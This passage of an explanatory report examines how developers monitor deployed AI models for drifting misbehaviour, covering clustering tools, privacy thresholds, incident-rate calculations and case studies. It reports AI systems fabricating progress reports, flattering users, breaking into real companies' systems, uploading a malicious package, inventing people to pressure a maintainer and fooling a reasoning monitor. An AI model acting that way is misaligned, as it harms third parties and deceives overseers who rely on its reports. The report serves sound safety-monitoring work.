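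2. Software turns each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then groups answers with similar numbers.
3. A model reads samples from each group and writes a title and a short description.
4. The system arranges the groups into broader categories, which staff can browse on a map.

When used for research, Clio discards groups with too few users or conversations, and a model removes any description that contains private information. Analysts see only the groups. In a test on 19,476 artificial conversations, Clio assigned 94% to the right broad category. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49. At that price, grouping the 70 million weekly sessions in the worked example would cost about $34,000 a week.

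Anthropic has used Clio to find abuse that no single conversation revealed. In one case, many accounts were asking Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke Anthropic's rules, but together they revealed a network of automated accounts producing spam, which the company banned. Clio also helped Anthropic find errors in its graders, which often missed translations of sexually explicit text and wrongly flagged descriptions of monsters' fighting abilities from Dungeons & Dragons.

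These successes mostly concern what users ask for, and a slow change in how the model replies is harder to find this way. The conversations of the man who suspects his colleagues would probably end up in a large group about problems at work, along with thousands of sensible ones. To separate them, an analyst would have to ask how the model responded to the user's suspicions, and would know to ask that only after identifying the behaviour.

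Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that if researchers ask a vaguer question, such as what went wrong in each conversation, Claude will find a fault in every one, however small. Claude also tends to exaggerate in its descriptions, and may call agreeing with a user "uncritical sycophancy". Anthropic measured Clio's accuracy only for the topics of conversations, and advises researchers not to apply those figures to judgements about Claude's behaviour.

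Clio is also poorly suited to tracking a rate over time. Two runs on the same conversations produce different groups, so a group that grows between March and June may have grown only because the software drew the boundaries differently. Anthropic recommends using fixed categories to measure how common something is, and using the groups to understand what each category contains. The groups can suggest a behaviour worth watching, but the developer then has to define it and build a grader for it.

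Mistakes are hard to notice when nobody reads the conversations. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a trial in which three outside research groups studied Claude conversations through Clio (since renamed Anthropic Insights). The researchers first tried their questions on WildChat, where they could check the results against the text. Some questions that worked there produced misleading categories on Claude's traffic, where casual and creative use is less common. Anthropic withheld all the answers to one of the University of Oxford's questions because it strongly suspected the wording had misled the model.

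### What privacy hides

The protections that keep individuals out of the results also remove rare behaviour. Each outside group in Anthropic's trial had a sample of about 250,000 conversations. A behaviour that occurs in 2 of every 100,000 conversations would appear about five times in such a sample, and about 50 times after a tenfold rise. If the system reported only groups of at least 100 conversations (an invented threshold), the behaviour would be missing from the results both times. Tamkin and colleagues say that Clio is not useful for finding rare behaviour and cannot prove that a behaviour is absent.

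Privacy specialists at Imperial College London tried to identify users from the published groups and failed, but they linked one group to a popular piece of open-source software. In response, Anthropic plans to raise its minimums substantially. Even so, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) argue in *CLIOPATRA* that protections of this kind cannot guarantee privacy, and they call for formal ones.

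The usual formal guarantee is *differential privacy*, under which adding or removing any one record can barely change the chance of any published result. Systems achieve this by adding random noise to their counts and withholding categories whose noisy count is too low. Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *SHIP*, set the cut-off at

τ = 1 + σ × Φ⁻¹(1 − δ)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and δ is the chance of publishing a category that contains only one record. The function Φ⁻¹ converts that chance into a number of standard deviations. If σ is 13 and δ is one in ten million, the cut-off is about 69. A behaviour with 50 cases in the sample would have about an 8% chance of appearing in the results, and one with five cases would have practically no chance.

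The noise does not grow with the amount of data, which helps large developers. Across all 70 million weekly sessions, the same behaviour would have 1,400 cases even before the rise, far above the cut-off. But a system must divide a limited privacy allowance among its questions and levels of detail, so each additional question raises the cut-off for the rest. SHIP partly makes up for this by having an AI model suggest categories that the noise may have hidden. The model could easily suggest "side effects of medicines", but it would be unlikely to suggest a category as unexpected as goblins.

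In *URANIA*, Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025) measured how much detail a formal privacy guarantee removes. They ran a simplified version of Clio and a differentially private alternative on a public collection of chatbot conversations, then checked how many of the first system's topics also appeared in the second system's summaries. The share was 72% with the weakest privacy setting and 8% with the strongest, which also cut the number of groups from about 3,700 to 300. The first small tightening reduced the number of summaries by 11% but the topics covered by 36%, which suggests that some kinds of conversation disappear early, though the researchers could not tell which.

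At the strongest setting, an AI grader comparing individual summaries from the two systems preferred the private one 64% of the time. The private summaries may have been more concise, but a developer relying on that score would not have known that most of the topics were missing.

These losses affect outside researchers more than the developer's own safety staff. When Anthropic uses Clio to look for abuse, it turns off the minimum group size, and a small number of authorised people can trace results to accounts. Even they can work only with conversations the company has kept and is allowed to examine.

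### Users who become upset

*Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes a method OpenAI has tried that starts from users' reactions. The idea is that people respond differently when a model has let them down, even if they don't say so or don't realise it. A reasoning model searches past ChatGPT conversations for users whose mood gets worse, considers whether ChatGPT did something to cause it, explains what went wrong, and groups similar cases.

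Conversations in which the user's mood worsened were about twice as likely as others to break the rules in OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave. The faults that the method found were varied:

- ChatGPT promised to work on a task in the background, which it could not do, and invented progress reports for hours.
- It wrote a spreadsheet program that deleted whole rows, after an ambiguous request, without asking what the user meant or suggesting a backup.
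- It ended eight replies in a row by asking whether the user wanted it to continue, when it could simply have continued.

The last example is a small frequency harm within one session, because each question is reasonable and only the repetition is annoying. The method also found known differences between GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 without being told what to look for. More capable graders did better. GPT-5 found more of the real problems than OpenAI's older reasoning models o3 and o1, with fewer false alarms, and its severity ratings were closer to those of human experts.

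If 1% of ordinary conversations break a rule, a doubled rate means that 2% of conversations in which the user's mood worsens do. Users in the other 98% may have been upset about something else, so a grader still has to identify the violations. Worsening mood is mainly useful for choosing which conversations to review closely.

It is also the wrong signal for detecting flattery. A user whose rash plan the model has just praised enthusiastically is likely to feel better, so the method might have missed much of what was wrong with the April 2025 update. It is the wrong signal, too, when the harm falls on someone other than the user. Sheahan describes a case in which ChatGPT polished messages asking another person for a gift card, a common pattern in romance scams. The system detected the case only because the user's messages sounded distressed, which Sheahan calls a fortunate catch.

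Sheahan says OpenAI does not use users' mood as a goal for its models. A model trained to keep users cheerful would probably become more flattering, and fewer of its failures would then show up as unhappy users.

### Normalisation of deviance

Even when staff notice a fault, they may get used to it. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this *normalisation of deviance* in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), a study of the space shuttle that broke up shortly after launch in January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. A rubber seal in one of the booster rockets had failed on a cold morning. Hot gas had damaged these seals on earlier flights, but the shuttle came back safely each time, and the people responsible gradually came to treat the damage as an acceptable risk.

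*The Normalization of Deviance in AI* (Willison, 2025) discusses an essay by the security researcher Johann Rehberger that applies the idea of normalization of deviance to prompt injection. Companies keep releasing AI products that are open to such attacks, and no attack has yet caused a widely known economic loss. Willison worries that people will not take the danger seriously until one does.

The same process can hide drift even from people who are looking directly at it. Suppose a team accepts an update as long as a mild fault is no more than 10% more common than in the current version. After 24 updates that all follow this rule, the fault can be nearly ten times as common as at the start. This is the moving baseline from the previous section, but here it may exist only in people's sense of what is normal. A written limit based on the original rate would prevent this, provided that nobody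 raises the limit whenever the rate gets close.

The GPT-4o launch does not fully fit Vaughan's idea of normalisation, because it was a single decision that went wrong in public within days, and OpenAI responded by giving testers' doubts more weight. Normalisation would have been more likely if the launch had gone well, because OpenAI would then have been less likely to believe the next tester who said that a model felt off. Vaughan's idea is also easiest to apply after a disaster. Organisations accept many small departures from their rules that never hurt anyone, and a developer cannot stop for every oddity and still release models.

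### What practitioners say is missing

The report by Rao and colleagues collects the views of people who do this work. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology held three workshops in April and May 2025 with more than 200 participants from government, companies and universities, and its staff also reviewed 87 papers. The report lists opinions from notes taken at the time, so it can't show how common each problem is. The workshops also took place before OpenAI and Anthropic published most of the monitoring studies described here.

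Participants said that they had no trusted standards to monitor against and that it was often unclear what to measure. Monitoring is also difficult because the right measures depend on how people use a system, there are few correct answers to compare with, and pop-up surveys tend to attract only unhappy users. Participants also mentioned Goodhart's law and the *streetlight effect*, the habit of searching where data are easy to get instead of where the problem is likely to be. Thumbs-up ratings are an example of such easy data, since developers receive many of them without any effort.

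The participants disagreed, or had no answer, about how often to measure. Some asked whether a new evaluation should run on a fixed schedule or after an event such as an incident. Drift is a strong reason for a fixed schedule, because a slow change in users may produce no event. The interval also matters, because in the worked example a team that measured once a quarter could find a rate four and a half times as high as the rate it last measured.

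The final gap is in what happens after somebody finds a problem. One participant asked, "If anything is found, who can act on it?" Others said that there was often no plan for handling an anomaly, and that companies have little incentive to report incidents. When OpenAI's testers felt that something was off in April 2025, they could say so, but their doubts alone could not stop the launch. The company has since changed that rule for new models. Acting is harder when a model is already in service, because someone would have to withdraw or repair a product that users like, based on a slow rise in a behaviour that most of them have never complained about.

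## How a rising rate becomes a serious incident

A slow rise may prompt no action until someone is badly hurt. How soon that happens depends on how common the behaviour has become and what share of cases cause grave harm.

### What counts as a serious incident

The European Union's AI Act gives a legal definition. As DLA Piper (2025), a law firm, quotes it, a serious incident is an "incident or malfunctioning of an AI system" that directly or indirectly leads to one of these outcomes:

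- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

According to Taylor Wessing (2025), another law firm, the European Commission's draft guidance defines serious harm to health to include life-threatening illness, even temporary impairment of the body, and any condition that causes or prolongs a hospital stay. A psychotic episode that led to hospitalization would seem to qualify if an AI system contributed to it. Freshfields notes that this guidance concerns high-risk systems. Companies whose general-purpose models present systemic risk must separately report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office.

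The word "indirectly" matters for chatbots because they mostly contribute to harm through what the user does next. The definition also doesn't consider how often a model misbehaves. A developer probably has no serious incident to report if dangerous medical advice becomes ten times as common but no victim comes to light. One death after someone follows the advice is a serious incident, even if the model gives such advice less often than ever.

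A *long-tail incident* is a serious incident that is the rare, severe outcome of a more common behaviour. If a model urges people to stop taking a prescribed medicine, most will ignore the advice, ask a pharmacist, or stop for a few days without lasting harm, but a few may die.

### The expected number of incidents

The expected number of long-tail incidents is a product of three numbers:

expected number = sessions × rate × chance of a severe outcome per case

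If cases are independent and severe outcomes are rare, the chance of at least one incident is

1 − e^(−expected number)

In the worked example, the model gives the bad medical advice about 117,000 times over the 21 weeks. If one case in 100,000 ends in a death, the expected number of deaths is 1.17, and the chance of at least one is about 69%. If the rate had stayed at 2 per 100,000 sessions, the model would have given the advice 29,400 times, with 0.29 expected deaths and a 25% chance of at least one.

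The one in 100,000 is invented, and for real behaviours nobody knows this number well. It matters a great deal:

| Severe outcomes | Expected number with drift | Chance of at least one, with drift | Chance of at least one, without |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 cases | 11.7 | over 99.9% | 95% |
| 1 in 100,000 cases | 1.17 | 69% | 25% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 cases | 0.12 | 11% | 3% |

Drift quadruples the expected number of deaths in every row. In the top row, a death would have occurred even without drift. In the bottom row, there would probably have been no deaths despite the drift.

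The risk is also concentrated in the later weeks. At the week 0 rate, the developer could expect one death every 71 weeks, and at the week 20 rate, one every seven. With drift, the cumulative chance of at least one death passes 50% in week 16, whereas it would take almost a year without drift.

An early alarm helps, but it can't undo what has already happened. The CUSUM chart in the earlier example raised its alarm in week 13. If the developer had restored the original rate from week 14, the chance of a death over the whole period would have been about 43%.

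### Reading only the fatal session

Suppose a user dies in week 20 and an investigator reads the transcript. The model had told the user to stop taking a heart medicine. The user lived alone, had just missed an appointment, and had a condition that made stopping unusually dangerous. At that week's rate, about one session in 500 million is fatal, so the investigator calls the death a freak event.

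This describes the session fairly, but a severe outcome nearly always needs an unlucky combination of circumstances, so the details will look very unusual whether or not the rate has risen. Without drift, the chance of a fatal session would have been one in 5 billion, and the transcript could have been identical. The investigator also never meets the thousands of other people who received the same advice that week and survived.

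At the week 20 rate, nine in ten cases would not have occurred at the baseline rate, so there is a 90% chance that this death was one of the extra cases. The investigator can't work that out from the death alone, because exactly one death over the 21 weeks is only about 1.7 times as likely with the drift as without it. To learn more, the investigator has to count how often the same advice appears in that week's traffic and compare that with the count from six months earlier.

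Counting deaths would be too slow a way to monitor the deployment. Detecting even a tenfold rise in something this rare takes about 5 billion sessions from before the rise and another 5 billion from after it, according to the formula for comparing two rates. Each set is nearly a year and a half of traffic. A developer who wants to act in time has to count the common behaviour instead and accept some uncertainty about how often it leads to a death.

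### OpenAI's estimates of users in distress

OpenAI's estimates from October 2025 are the best-known public figures on behaviour that might lead to such incidents. *An Echo Chamber of One* (Au Yeung, Morrin and colleagues, 2026) converts the first two user shares into numbers of people, assuming 800 million weekly users. The same calculation gives the third number.

| Possible signs of | Share of weekly users | People | Share of messages |
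|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

One person can show several signs, so the rows overlap and should not be added up. In the suicide row, the user figure covers explicit signs of planning or intent, while the message figure includes implicit signs of suicidal thoughts.

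OpenAI warns that small differences in method can change the numbers a lot. To find a useful share of the real cases, it has to accept some false positives from its detection system. If the system wrongly flagged one message in 10,000 as a sign of psychosis or mania, false positives alone could produce the 0.01%. Au Yeung and colleagues add that nobody outside the company has validated the figures.

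These appear to be the latest shares OpenAI has published. With a billion weekly users, they would mean 700,000 people in the first row and 1.5 million in each of the others, but they may well have changed since. OpenAI said at the time that later measurements might not be comparable, so a future figure of 0.10% for psychosis or mania would not by itself establish a rise.

The table describes users in distress, but the rate in the incident formula is the share of sessions in which someone is in danger *and* the model responds badly. OpenAI reports that an update to GPT-5 cut undesired responses in live traffic by about 65% for severe mental illness, 65% for suicide and self-harm, and 80% for emotional reliance, but it doesn't give the rates before the update. If 1% of the 560,000 people used to get a bad response each week, the update cut that number from 5,600 to about 2,000. If 10% did,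 the update cut it from 56,000 to about 20,000. Clinicians agreed on whether a response was bad only 71% to 77% of the time.

### What these rates can show about causes

Many people are in distress whether or not they use a chatbot. According to MindSite News' *Suicidal Thinking Is Falling Among Teens And Youth, New Federal Report Shows* (2025), 1.8% of American adults made a suicide plan in 2024, up from 1.4% in 2021. If ChatGPT's users made plans at the 2024 rate, and each person who did told ChatGPT about it in roughly four weeks of the year, about 0.15% of users would mention a plan in any given week. OpenAI's figure is therefore about what one might see if ChatGPT had no effect on anyone, but it is equally compatible with ChatGPT making some people worse and helping others.

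The same goes for deaths. More than 49,000 Americans a year died by suicide in 2022 and 2023, or about 15 per 100,000 people. At that rate, about 15,000 out of 100 million American users would die by suicide each year, some of them coincidentally after long conversations with a chatbot. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* relays a Wall Street Journal report that linked at least seven suicides, a murder-suicide and a mass shooting to extended ChatGPT conversations in 2025. We can't tell from such a tally whether ChatGPT increased the number of deaths. The transcripts may still be strong evidence about a particular case, for instance if the model encouraged the person.

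Medical records provide a check from outside the company. In *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) searched the notes of 215,712 people who received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center between December 2022 and April 2026. The notes recorded that chatbot use had made psychosis worse in 28 of them (0.013%), all with a diagnosed psychotic disorder. Seventeen of the 28 were having their first psychotic episode. The researchers judged that the chatbot had amplified existing symptoms in 18 cases and triggered new symptoms in a previously healthy person in 3.

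Bergson and colleagues say their 0.013% converges with OpenAI's estimates. This agreement means very little, because their figure is a share of psychiatric patients over more than three years, while OpenAI's are shares of users in a week and of messages. The researchers also found that 24 of the 28 cases came after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, but noted that their design cannot establish causation. More than half of the study period fell after that date, and chatbot use was growing quickly.

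Danish researchers searched more than ten million clinical notes on nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and twenty misspellings, PsyPost reports. The number of notes describing possibly harmful use rose clearly over time. But Søren Dinesen Østergaard, one of the researchers, told Neuroscience News that part of the increase probably came from staff becoming more aware of chatbots. The staff who write the notes are in effect the grader, so this is the problem with changing graders discussed earlier. Østergaard also thinks the records miss most cases, which is plausible, since a doctor who never asks about chatbots will have nothing to write down.

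Reports from users and relatives give more detail on how individual cases develop. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) analysed 185 of them, including 4 that mentioned a death by suicide. About a third mentioned earlier mental illness, and only 5.9% mentioned earlier psychosis. Among the 64 that gave a length of use, the median was 12 months. That length is consistent with harm building up over many sessions, but people chose to send in these accounts, and the study has no comparison group of long-term users who stayed well.

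Au Yeung and colleagues regard the causal claim as unproven, as does a literature review, *The Parallel Consultation*. Giving an update to a random half of users, as described earlier, would provide better evidence. The developer could then measure how often each version endorses a delusion, and probably also whether users become more certain of it. Deaths are too rare to compare this way, and the developer never learns of most hospital admissions.

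### Whether small faults precede disasters

Safety engineers have argued for almost a century about whether minor accidents predict major ones. Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurer, gave the most influential answer in *Industrial Accident Prevention* (1931). He estimated that of every 330 similar accidents, 300 cause no injury, 29 cause a minor injury and one causes a major injury. Many companies concluded that reducing minor accidents would reduce major ones in proportion.

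The incident formula makes the same assumption when it multiplies every case by one fixed chance of a severe outcome. Heinrich's critics have good reasons to doubt it. In *Reviewing Heinrich* (2011), Fred Manuele objected that nobody can check the ratios, because Heinrich's original data are unavailable, and that severe injuries often have different causes from minor ones. In *Accidents and Fatal Accidents* (1998), Saloniemi and Oksanen found that Finnish construction tended to have fewer deaths in years with more reported accidents. One possible reason is that careful employers report more.

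The mistake can be deadly. In March 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people. Preventing falls and cuts does little to prevent an explosion, but an independent panel led by James Baker, a former US secretary of state, concluded that BP had taken its improving record on personal injuries as a sign that it was also managing the risk of fires and explosions well.

A developer could make the same mistake with a grader that is too broad. Suppose it counts 100,000 cases of "bad medical advice", 95,000 about vitamins and skin creams and 5,000 about heart medicines and insulin. One in 10 million of the vitamin and skin cream cases ends in death, compared with one in 10,000 of the others, so the expected number of deaths is about 0.51. If the developer halves the vitamin and skin cream cases, the total count falls by almost half, but the expected number of deaths falls by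 only about 1%. The count is a useful warning only if the cases in it are the kind that can lead to the disaster.

Other theorists look at how an organisation changes over time. In *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997), Jens Rasmussen described work as happening within a set of limits. Managers push it away from the point where the organisation runs out of money, and staff push it away from the point where the workload becomes unbearable. Both pressures tend to move it towards the limit of safety. Each person makes sensible local adjustments, but the remaining safety margin depends on what everyone else is doing, which no one person can see.

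Sidney Dekker developed this idea in *Drift into Failure* (2011). One of his main cases is Alaska Airlines flight 261, which crashed into the Pacific in January 2000 and killed all 88 people aboard. A screw mechanism that controlled part of the tail had worn out for lack of grease. The manufacturer originally recommended greasing it every 300 to 350 flight hours, but after a series of extensions the airline was greasing it about every 2,550 hours. Each new interval was a moderate change from the last, and the planes kept landing safely. This is much like a developer comparing each update with the previous one.

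Hindsight makes such stories more convincing than they should be. In experiments in the 1970s, Baruch Fischhoff found that people who know how events turned out overestimate how predictable the outcome was. The Alaska Airlines case and Vaughan's study of the Challenger launch also start from a disaster and leave out the organisations that made similar compromises without having one.

If 100 deployments with the tenfold drift and 100 without it are otherwise like the constructed deployment, about 69 of the first group and 25 of the second will have a death. Someone who studies only those 94 will find drift in 73% of them and may conclude that drift leads to disaster. Drift does raise the risk, but about 31 of the drifting deployments will have no death, so it is a poor predictor of what will happen to any one deployment.

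### When the milder forms were already known

Anthropic has investigated how far milder misbehaviour foreshadowed a set of serious AI incidents. In seven runs of security exercises, four Claude models broke into real companies' systems. Claude was told it had no internet access, but a set-up error had left it connected. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which most Python software comes. Fifteen systems installed it, and one leaked a password that Claude used to get into a security company's database.

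Anthropic attributes the incidents to biased reasoning, in which the model explains away evidence that its targets are real, and to recklessness in pursuit of a task. It had already published reports of milder forms of both in its models. For example, Claude Fable 5 described price-fixing as unethical, then rationalised doing it in a simulated business.

This supports the view that small deviations come before large ones, but it is doubtful that tracking their rate would have given a clear warning. Anthropic's checks before release did not reveal how severe the problem was. When the company later built a test for biased reasoning, it found that the habit had generally become less common from one production model to the next. Mythos 5 did unusually badly on tests of these behaviours, so such a test might have flagged it. But Anthropic thought of the test only after the incidents, and choosing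 the right measure beforehand would have been much harder.

### Sudden incidents

The strongest objection to watching rates is that many serious incidents start abruptly, with no slow rise beforehand, and anyone who reads the right session can see what is wrong.

Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, is an example. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July 2025, an update restored some old instructions. Grok then praised Hitler and suggested that people with Jewish surnames were more likely to spread hate online, according to ARY News' *xAI apologizes for Grok's offensive posts* (2025). Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports that the update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the chatbot.

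xAI found the cause by experimenting with the instructions. Its explanation, which Willison (2025) quotes, blames three of them. One told Grok not to be afraid of offending "people who are politically correct", another to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and a third to reply like a human and keep things engaging. In a thread that already contained hate speech, Grok joined in. A weekly count would have been useless here, since the whole episode fitted inside a day. A reviewer who saw one of the posts would have known enough to switch Grok off.

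The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a different kind of sudden incident in July 2026, described in its *Incident Report*. It was testing agents on a simulated hacking challenge, and had deliberately left internet access on and switched off the developers' safeguards against hacking. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no real-world harm, so the event might not meet the EU's definition of a serious incident, though AISI treats it as serious.

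AISI found the problem through a security alert, not by spotting a trend. On 28 July its security team noticed data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Staff began reading the agent's activity within minutes and had stopped every run within an hour of the alert, but the behaviour had started three days earlier.

The figures imply that Mythos 5 misbehaved in 9 of its 43 runs in this setting, often enough that someone who read ten at random would have had about a 90% chance of finding a case. Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* reports that when Anthropic later replayed the incident from one point in the transcript, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of the replays, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models. Telling the model that its target was a real person unrelated to the test did not reduce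 the attacks, according to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*.

So a behaviour can almost never occur across a deployment and still be very likely in one unusual situation. The overall rate will stay near zero until people start putting the model in that situation, and the first case may already be serious. The replays measure the behaviour's probability only in a chosen situation. A developer could run such tests before release if it thought of the situation in time.

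### Which incidents a rate would have warned of

| Incident | How it began | Would a rate have warned the developer? |
|---|---|---|
| Grok's posts, July 2025 | One update, overnight | No. One post was enough |
| ChatGPT's sycophantic update, April 2025 | One update, over two days | Yes, if OpenAI had measured sycophancy before launch |
| Deaths linked to long ChatGPT conversations, 2025 | Over weeks or months of use | Possibly, from how often the model endorsed delusions or encouraged self-harm |
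| Claude's break-ins during security exercises, 2026 | Within single runs | Doubtful. Milder forms were known, but generally becoming rarer |
| Mythos 5's attack on a software project, July 2026 | Within single runs | Not from ordinary traffic, though repeated tests of the same situation might have |

None of these is a documented case of a developer watching a harmful rate climb for months and then suffering the incident it pointed to. The deaths come closest, but we lack evidence of the rate itself. This doesn't prove that sudden incidents are more common. Newspapers report a shocking post within hours, while a harm that built up over a year may end as a death that nobody connects with a chatbot. But incidents that nobody has identified are poor evidence for a theory too, and sudden incidents are much better established on the public record.

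Checks on single sessions are essential for catching such cases, and developers can run them at large scale. After its incidents, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The review found the same four incidents and no others as bad. These incidents involved seven runs, or about 1.5 per 100 million, which is too few to visibly change a chart of any rate.

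Checking a session can also stop an action before it does damage. Anthropic found that its new live monitors reliably catch the behaviour in these incidents. The safeguards that block dangerous hacking requests in Claude Fable 5 would have stopped all three incidents that Anthropic studied in depth. Another monitor, which reads the model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the worst one because it also treated Claude's claim to be in a simulation as true. Adding up that monitor's results across sessions would not have exposed this weakness, because it would be present in every session.

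OpenAI notifies the police when a conversation shows an imminent and credible risk to others, but even an accurate total of such conversations does not identify whom to protect. Even a system that follows one user over time can be too slow. The charity Common Sense Media tested ChatGPT for Teens with more than a dozen accounts and found that parents received alerts only for accounts with weeks of conversations on sensitive topics, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day*. OpenAI disputes the test, saying that much of it may have finished before the parental controls were fully active.
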